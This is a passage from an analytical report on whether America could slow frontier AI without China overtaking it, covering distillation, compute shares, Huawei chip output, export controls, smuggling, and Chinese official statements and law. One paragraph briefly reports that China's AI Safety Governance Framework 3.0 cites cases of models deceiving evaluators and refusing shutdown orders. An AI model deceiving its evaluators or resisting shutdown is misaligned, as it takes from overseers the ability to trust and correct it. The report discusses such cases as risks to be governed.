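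Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, but its equally powerful models are less safe, and both countries stay in the dangerous period for longer. Limiting capability research to 5% of compute throughout, with 25% for safety, spreads out the delay and gives a global risk of 41%.

This challenges the view of the AI Futures Project, which proposed versions of both rules. The group thinks a cap on risk is the best system if governments can run it well, precisely because it slows progress late, when extra time is most valuable. Its cap is more flexible than the fixed one in Gan's simulation, since the government could relax it if China sped up. The group also concedes that spending longer at lower capability levels might be better if rivals can easily steal or distil American models.

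### What would make diffusion smaller

Diffusion's share of Chinese progress could fall for two reasons, which would have opposite effects on how long an American lead lasts. American companies might get better at blocking diffusion. Gan finds that halving δ lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and the longest safe pause would then cut the global risk to 18% instead of 29%. Alternatively, Chinese companies might improve their own research until they need less help, and an American lead of the same size would then run out sooner.

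Some evidence from this autumn suggests that blocking distillation works. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in the Business Times, cites unnamed people who say that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that safeguards have slowed Moonshot too. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an older model, and claims that a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If that is true, Chinese companies have more research strength of their own than the delay suggests.

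The safeguards don't stop everything. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, compared with 16 million in February. The increase could reflect more copying, better detection or a longer counting period. American companies can also reduce diffusion by keeping their best models to themselves, since nobody can distil a model without access to it.

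Anthropic thinks that both stopping distillation and cutting off China's access to American chips could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company has a commercial interest in both measures. A lead that long would make a slowdown much easier. In the 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined using six months of a two-year lead to make AI safe. He also said that without such a lead, the argument that China would "just jump ahead" was "absolutely correct".

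The next few Chinese releases should make it clearer how much the companies relied on copying, but the evidence will be hard to interpret. New American limits on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, and one person cited by The Business Times thinks they could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. If the model is that late, the delay may be due to the shortage of chips as well as the shortage of outputs from American models to train on.

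## Whether China or any other state could lead on its own chips

Once Chinese companies ran out of American work to copy, they would need large experiments and training runs of their own to make further progress. China has far less compute than the United States, and much of what it has comes from American-designed chips.

### Who has the compute

Chips vary widely in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, began shipping the H100 in 2022, and a chip that computes twice as fast counts as two. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), estimates that the world's total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

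According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI also found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%. Much of the difference between the two Chinese figures comes from smuggled chips, which the lower figure leaves out and which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at about 3% of the world's total.

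China's share of compute is about 11% when measured by electricity, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of the systems. A tenth is a fair working estimate, and at that share the United States has about seven times as much compute as China.

The gap between individual sites is even larger. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

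### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about four times as many AI chips as Huawei in 2026, and that each Nvidia chip will have about seven times the rated performance of a Huawei chip. The 2028 row in the table assumes that Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, a component explained below.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
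| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | about 25% |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million | under 4% |
| H100-equivalents, 2028 | about 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 1% |

The United States has other chip suppliers besides Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, add to China's total, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

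SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's new processors. Export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about twice as many, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last through 2030.

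Memory is the tighter limit for now. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce it. Chinese companies bought more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Huawei can probably buy in China. Together these chips amount to roughly half a million H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. A self-reliant Huawei might therefore slightly exceed the 1% in the table if it kept making the chips with slower memory.

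Chinese memory production should grow quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per unit of memory rises from about threefold to ninefold. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

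These figures may understate what Huawei can do. Some AI work depends more on how fast memory delivers data than on how fast the processor calculates, and measured by memory speed, Huawei's share in 2028 would be 3.2%. Huawei also links up to 8,192 chips into one system, against Nvidia's 72, which partly makes up for weak individual chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to power training. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

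Chinese companies have had mixed results training large models on Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but, according to Epoch AI, went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run. The food-delivery company Meituan says it has since trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If Meituan is right, China can already train large models without American chips. But even if every accelerator matched an H100, the cluster would have only about 4% of the compute of Colossus 2.

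### Electricity

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Anthropic counts cheap and abundant energy among China's strengths. Horinger uses 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would together need less than two gigawatts, a tiny amount for China's grid.

China currently has more electricity than its chips can use. Cheap electricity lets operators run inefficient processors at a tolerable cost. The surplus would do little for China in a slowdown that began next year, but it could become a serious advantage in the 2030s if Chinese factories start producing chips by the tens of millions while American companies struggle to connect new data centres to the grid.

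### What the controls cover, and what gets through

The export controls cover high-bandwidth memory as well as advanced chips and many chip-making machines. Washington made one large exception this year, for the H200, an Nvidia chip two generations behind the company's best. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to consider H200 sales case by case. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, and the chips had to pass through the United States, where independent testers checked them and they incurred a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips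 To China*.

In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as negligible. The first chips reached the mainland in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each buyer was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

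Washington does not seem to have been the main obstacle to Nvidia's chip sales in China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Beijing withheld permission for large imports because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them.

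About 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At roughly $25,000 each, the price Epoch AI's smuggling cases imply for an H100, the quarter's $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia sold much of the stock in other quarters or one of the figures is wrong.

An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so the stock of 600,000, if it is real, would provide two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output this year. Beijing could let the chips into China at short notice if an American slowdown convinced it that it could take the lead.

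Chinese companies have also used American chips without importing them, by renting computing capacity abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in South-East Asia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

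That changed on 19 November with a new rule, which BIS (2026) presents as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work across linked sites, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips already in a foreign data centre can also need a new licence if the centre starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*.

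It is too early to judge the rule's effect. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so many can keep serving them until February. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. A company like ByteDance both runs those systems and trains models, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a rented chip is running recommendations or training a model. BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, so anyone who challenges the rule in court could argue that BIS lacks that power without one.

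Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how much compute China rents. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*. At $40,000 each, the lower figure would buy about 1.1 million of the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI uses for comparison. Some of that revenue must come from customers with no link to China, because the rules also require licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Still, judging by the forecast, rented compute could matter as much to China as the compute it has at home.

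Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, then allows for undetected cases by assuming that investigators probably find about a quarter. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. Epoch combines these into an estimate of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total compute. Customs data also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

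### How long a freeze would last

A lead in compute gives the leader an amount of time that is easy to calculate. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's training compute when the leader freezes the scale of its training. If the rival's compute grows by a factor g each year, it reaches the leader's scale after

t = ln(10) / ln(g) years.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the rival needs about two and a half years. The table shows how many years it needs at other growth rates and from other starting points.

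| Growth of the rival's compute per year | Rival starts with a fifth | Rival starts with a tenth | Rival starts with a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 times | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 2.5 times | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 3.3 times | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The growth rate matters more than the starting share. If the rival's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, starting with a twentieth instead of a tenth adds only nine months. If its compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead, it needs more than three extra years.

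China's computing power would probably grow more slowly than the world's, because the world's growth mostly reflects American companies buying chips that China cannot legally import. If smuggled chips are a third of China's compute, it had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's output this year would multiply that by about 1.4. At that pace, China would need more than six years to close a tenfold gap. Money is also a constraint, since China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

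But growth on Chinese chips would be uneven. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output will barely rise before 2028 and, in the optimistic case, then jump to 12–18 million in 2030. That would give China ten times its present compute in about 2031. Imports, smuggling and renting would all bring that date forward.

A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could train with a fifth as much as the leader if it devoted twice as large a share of its compute to training. At 2.5 times annual growth, it would then catch up in 1.8 years. If it instead kept the same training share as the leader but halved the compute needed for a given result every year, it would catch up in about 1.4 years, unless the leader kept improving its own methods while its training scale stayed frozen.

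Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, rather than the years this arithmetic implies, because Chinese companies copy, use compute efficiently and concentrate their chips on a few models. Matching the models that a stopped leader already has is therefore much easier than matching the compute used to train them. That is why China could catch up in about nine months, as estimated earlier, but need two and a half years or more to reach the leader's training scale. If a slowdown lasted longer than nine months, America could lose its lead in models, but it would probably keep its lead in chips, which American companies could use to speed up again.

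### Whether controls make a slowdown affordable

Amodei wants tighter chip controls while he seeks an agreement on pace. Anthropic's paper contains much of the reasoning for those controls, although it does not discuss a slowdown as such. Anthropic argues that algorithmic progress cannot replace compute because researchers need compute to run the experiments that find better algorithms. A country with more chips therefore also improves its methods faster, and this advantage grows as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic also thinks Chinese companies would find distillation harder with less compute.

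Anthropic expects a close race to make safety harder on both sides, because developers would rush their releases and governments would be reluctant to regulate. It thinks talks with China on safety have the best prospects when America is far ahead. If controls did produce the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic predicts, American companies could pause for six months and still be at least six months ahead. But the pause would use up part of the lead that Anthropic wants the United States to keep for influence over global rules.

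Two estimates give the argument some support. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that Huawei will make two to three million H100-equivalents in total from 2026 to 2028. Selling the chips would therefore undo a large part of the lead that makes a slowdown safer.

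Critics of the controls reply that they push China to build its own chip industry and make cooperation less likely. Both complaints have some merit. Epoch AI thinks the controls work, but says they could also strengthen Huawei, because shortages push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, where they find software faults that Huawei then fixes. Nvidia built much of its lead through the same kind of customer feedback. As for cooperation, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures after BIS announced its remote-access rule four days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

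Anthropic answers that China was spending heavily on its chip industry, through programmes such as Made in China 2025, years before the controls. IFP, a Washington think tank, adds that Beijing can guarantee demand for Chinese chips by keeping American ones out, so selling more to China would do little to slow its chipmakers. This year's events support IFP's argument, since Beijing rejected most of the H200 chips that Washington allowed to be sold. The critics could respond that China learned not to rely on American supply only because the United States had cut it off before, which is also consistent with these events. In either case, relaxing the controls now would probably not persuade China to give up on its own chips.

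The dates also weaken the critics' case against a short slowdown. Even on optimistic assumptions, Chinese chips would not arrive in very large numbers until about 2030, well after a one-year slowdown beginning in 2027 had ended. A long pause, however, would give China time to build the industry that the controls now deny it.

A slowdown could also weaken the controls. Nvidia has said that losing sales under the new rule won't reduce its revenue, because other buyers are waiting for its chips. If a slowdown led American companies to cut their orders, Nvidia would have more reason to lobby for sales to China, as it did in 2025. This pressure would be weaker if the slowdown limited training but let companies keep buying chips to serve customers.

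### Other states

Even if the United States and China both slowed, a third state would be unlikely to take the lead for several years. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute behind the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". Europe 2031 projects that in 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's compute, China 15% and everyone else outside the United States 11%, leaving about 69% for the United States.

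Most of the chips in those other countries come from American designers. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models, trains on Nvidia chips, and so do most Indian developers. The Gulf states have used their money and energy to attract American companies. Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025, is an American-supplied project on Emirati land. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also need American licences for advanced chips, so Washington could slow their projects.

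Russia is in a weaker position. It belongs to the same restricted group as China under the new rule, so its companies face the same limits on renting, and it has no factory that can make advanced AI chips. It could benefit from others' open-weight models, but it has no obvious way to build a frontier model itself.

The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Japanese companies make much of the equipment that chip factories need. Neither country has a developer close to the American frontier, so they would mainly influence a slowdown through what they sell to China. For example, American controls cover one American company's machines for etching connections through stacked chips, but Epoch AI notes that those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron remain uncontrolled. The Dutch company Besi makes machines that bond chips together,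 a type Huawei will need to stack its processors. Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in early 2025 and 45% by the end of that year. If American allies disagreed with a slowdown, or just wanted the business, they could help China catch up sooner through these sales.

### Whether American companies could leave

A binding American slowdown might tempt companies to move their work to a country without one, but they would have trouble taking their compute along. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. These suppliers are all American, so a law that capped training could apply to them too. A developer that moved to Paris or Abu Dhabi would have to keep renting from them or find a foreign supplier, which would almost certainly use American-designed chips.

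Washington could also make those chips harder to get. Under the November rule, America still claims control over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever the chips go. In the five countries that now need licences, companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments, so a company that moved its headquarters abroad would lose the exemption. The remote-access rule could be a model for limiting chip rentals by companies that leave to avoid a slowdown. But a government that had left companies to slow down voluntarily might not want to use these powers.

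If a slowdown limited only training on American soil, a company could easily avoid it by training a model in a foreign data centre while keeping its American offices. Large sites planned outside the United States, China and Europe add up to almost 24 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031, though many may never open. A slowdown would therefore have to cover what American companies do abroad as well.

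Researchers can move abroad more easily than data centres can. A few hundred who were unhappy with a slowdown could take a great deal of knowledge with them, and a government in the Gulf or Europe might welcome them. They would still need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the largest stock outside the United States that doesn't depend on American permission is in China.

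## What the Chinese government says about slowing AI

The chip shortage limits what China can do, but the third premise of the objection is about what China wants. In September, Chinese officials and state media responded angrily to Amodei's essay, mostly over its treatment of China. People who think China wants to race can cite this response, but officials said very little about whether anyone should build AI more slowly.

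### The replies to Amodei's essay

Other Americans had called for a slowdown this year before Amodei did, including Altman, several Anthropic executives and the signers of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, all by the end of July. According to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026), Chinese media gave those calls some coverage, but the Chinese government made no official statement about them.

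Amodei's essay added demands about China, including tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. The Foreign Ministry replied within two days. The contrast with earlier calls for a slowdown suggests that the demands provoked the reply more than the idea of a slowdown did. But the essay also got far more attention than those calls, and the ministry was answering a question from a Reuters reporter.

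Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun seems to have been objecting to people who call China a threat when he said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" serve no one's interest. The quotation comes from Xinhua's official English version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), where it sounds like a dismissal of AI risk. His Chinese words, as the business news site Yicai printed them, were closer to "spreading threat narratives of all kinds", and the reporter had asked him about the claim that Chinese AI threatens the United States.

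The next day a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to elaborate and to say how China assessed the risk of AI-made biological weapons, according to Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). His second answer was much softer. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he called on governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards" so that AI does not get out of control, and said that no country or company can find effective solutions alone. He did not say in either answer whether companies should slow down.

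The Commerce Ministry may not have replied to Amodei's essay. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) links the ministry's complaints to the American accusations of distillation, which the ministry had answered on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* reports that the ministry also offered constructive talks on AI between the two governments in that earlier answer.

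The most senior official to write about AI that weekend was Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service. His article appeared in a magazine published under China's internet regulator. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, quotes him as saying that "some countries" use their advantages in AI, and talk of national security, to keep others from advanced technology. The Insider presents this as an answer to the slowdown proposal, but the quoted passage is about export controls. Chen's article came out the day after Amodei's essay, so it had probably gone to press before the essay was published.

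Chen also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. If he believes that, an American slowdown would reduce this danger and give his ministry more time to strengthen China's defences. But the same fear is a reason for China to build equally strong models.

State media were harsher than the officials. Global Times, a nationalist newspaper, called the essay a Cold War script for AI. China Daily, a newspaper for foreign readers, described a "coordinated play" by three companies to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The China Daily editorial also said the United States and China should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

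### Slowing down and being held back

Nearly all these complaints are about exclusion or containment. China Daily wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a New York institute, told NPR that Beijing's obvious question for Washington is what cooperation on safety would look like while America restricts China's access to compute. Complaints about exclusion have continued after the quarrel over the essay. Yicai reported that on 16 November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning warned against "closed and exclusive" circles.

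The United States could meet China's objection to being excluded by inviting it to help write the rules and dropping the demand for tighter controls, but China would still have another reason for reluctance. If both countries slowed by the same proportion, the United States would stay ahead, so a follower may see even a fair-looking deal as a way to keep it behind. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, told the Guardian that Beijing sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in the American advantage, according to the Greek news site Enikos. He said that China was not open to a slowdown on American companies' terms, which leaves open whether it would accept one on other terms.

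Chinese commentators also doubt that the Americans are sincere about slowing down. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi quoted in Global Times, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wants the others to. American officials say much the same about China. Ma's prediction now looks too strong, since Amodei and Altman both say their companies have slowed some of their work, though outsiders have only their statements as evidence.

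The clearest Chinese argument against the idea of slowing AI came from Gao Wen, a scientist who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the committee that advises the government on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he told a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to the South China Morning Post's account in The Free Press Journal. He said regulators shouldn't hold back progress over any single worry. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, dates the panel to 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman each published a new essay on the pace of AI.

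Gao made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he thinks regulators should restrict. His concern is close to Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement, but Amodei wants to limit the speed of that process, while Gao wants to restrict only the dangerous systems. Gao's approach works only if somebody can recognise such a system in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, cautioned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

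Another panellist, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to powerful people with vested interests setting the pace of AI development, which he would leave to evidence and market forces. But he also wanted mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. None of his proposals would require a company to delay training its next model.

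These speakers rejected an American plan that would restrain China too. None of them asked American companies not to slow down, and a Chinese official has little reason to, since an American slowdown would help China catch up.

### What officials say about the risks

Chinese leaders have said for some time that people could lose control of AI. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second to Xi, spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. He said there could be serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace with the technology. Amodei describes nearly the same problem but wants to slow the technology, whereas Li wants to speed up governance.

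Xi has spoken in more general terms. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that he called for a "symphony of global cooperation" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. In Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, he says that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI. These aims are compatible with any pace of AI development.

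China's main international proposal is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it published at the same conference in July 2025. The plan supports risk assessment, safety testing and sharing information about threats. It also urges countries to spread AI through their economies, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. A year later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China was carrying out the plan (*Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

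The most detailed official account of the risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September, soon after Amodei's essay, but it was probably not a reply. TC260 has released a new version about once a year, and version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, TC260 also drew on 26 research institutes, universities and companies for the new version, work that would have been hard to finish over a weekend.

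Framework 3.0 finds a tendency towards recursive self-improvement in AI and says people should watch whether "the speed and direction of technological evolution may exceed human anticipation and control". It discusses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators and refused orders to shut down, and it asks developers to check safety during training. For AI agents, it recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and requiring a person to approve any high-risk action.

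Version 2.0 had already covered loss of control and the risk of extremists using AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. People's Daily's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* quotes a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory saying that the framework aimed to protect humanity's long-term survival. This complicates the argument by Kyle Chan of Brookings, in *China is scared of AI* (2026), that China worries less than America about AI as a threat to human existence, and much more about deepfakes of its leaders, forbidden opinions and social unrest. Chan is right about the binding rules, which mostly deal with political and social risks. The catastrophic risks appear mainly in guidance and in commentary about it.

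The framework's list of risks also serves China's interests. The framework classifies foreign export controls, which can cut off the supply of chips, as a safety risk inherent in AI. Its principles for trustworthy AI, set out in an appendix, include a right not to be forced to take sides. An American negotiator who accepted the whole document as common ground would be agreeing that American chip export controls are a safety risk.

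Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, one of China's most respected computer scientists, and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which would directly restrict recursive self-improvement. But the scientists risked little by signing the statement, and it committed neither government to anything.

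### What Chinese law requires

China has written more detailed AI rules than any other country, but none of them limits how fast a company may train stronger models. The main rules are below.

| Rule or document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023) | Binding | Training data and its annotation, security assessments and filing for certain public services |
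| Rules on labelling and humanlike chatbots | Binding | How finished products present themselves to users |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Government policy | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents |
| National standard for agent safety | In drafting, would be mandatory | Safety of AI agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | A broad list of risks and recommended safeguards |
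| TC260 guides on agents | Guidance, one still a draft | How to build, deploy and use agents securely |
| Comprehensive AI law | Not yet passed | Unknown |

The Interim Measures come closest to regulating training. They require companies to obtain and label their training data properly, and they let regulators inspect the data and the algorithms. But they apply only to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China, not to those that train a model and use it only internally. Companies that offer a public service may have to file with the regulator and pass a security assessment before launching it, but by then they have already trained the model.

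These procedures could delay a launch, and the data rules add some work before training, but neither seems to have had much effect on overall progress. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, judges that China built its registration and testing system without dramatically slowing innovation. The lag figures support his judgment, since Chinese models improved roughly in step with American ones while the rules were in force.

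Open-weight models weaken the rules further. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that publishing a model's parameters may not clearly count as offering a service to the public. The developer also loses most of its control over the model once others download it.

Framework 3.0 addresses training, but it is guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to see a model in development. Amodei's plan would put independent evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, while Chinese regulators check data, algorithms and products. As Zhao notes, American law gives evaluators no such right either, because Amodei's plan is still a proposal.

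Beijing could slow its AI companies without a new law, just as it kept out most of Nvidia's H200 chips this year without one. A government that can hold its companies back for the sake of self-reliance could also do so for safety. The lack of a legal limit on the pace of AI development therefore shows that Beijing hasn't chosen to slow AI, but not that it couldn't keep a promise to do so.

### How far the words predict conduct

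Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and binds nobody. Such a statement can still be informative, but only if speakers with some intentions are more likely to make it than speakers with others. Guo's call for AI "for good and for all" doesn't indicate whether China would slow down, because China would say this whether it planned to race or was ready to slow down.

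His rejection of Amodei's essay is slightly more informative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that China would match a slowdown on terms it considered fair. A China willing to do that might still have a 70% chance of answering this essay harshly, because the essay asked Washington to cut off China's access to chips. For a China determined to race, the chance might be 95%. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence, then lowers the observer's estimate from 30% to 24%. These inputs are only illustrative, but the result will be similar as long as both kinds of China had good reason to be angry. A harsh answer to an offer without the chip controls would be much stronger evidence that China would not match a slowdown.

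Audience matters too. Guo was speaking to foreign reporters, and the newspapers were writing for nationalist readers at home or for readers abroad. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told Global Times, in its report on Amodei's essay, that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* is more conciliatory than that quote. It warns that talk of a race leads each government to see the other's precautions as hostile, and it recommends small steps, such as exchanges on how to test AI for safety. The two positions are compatible, but a reader who saw only the first would misjudge Xiao's views.

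Private conversations might be more candid. Zhuang reports that some influential members of China's AI policy community have privately expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one response. This is some of the best evidence against the third premise. But the article doesn't name these people, so readers can't tell how close they are to the leadership. They were also talking to American researchers, whom they may have wanted to reassure. Zhuang also writes that China's wider technical and policy community "is in no way embracing pacing".

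Some of the official statements may be opening positions in a negotiation. Guo and the newspapers answered Amodei less than two weeks before Trump and Xi met. A government that hopes to trade restraint for access to chips has good reason not to offer restraint without getting anything in return. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry complained that American limits on remote computing and advanced chips were meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. China's refusals so far are consistent with a willingness to slow down in exchange for chips, but they are equally consistent with a plan to take the chips and keep racing. That is why Sheehan wants Washington to keep export controls out of the safety talks. He thinks governments do safety work badly when they do it as a concession.

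Gao advises the government but doesn't set its policy, and as the head of an AI laboratory he has his own reasons to oppose limits on AI research. Xue and the scientists who signed the red lines are also advisers at most. Chen and Li have authority, but Chen wrote about threats to China and Li about governance. Of these speakers, only Gao directly argued against slowing down. On this evidence, nobody with the power to order a Chinese slowdown has publicly ruled one out or offered one.

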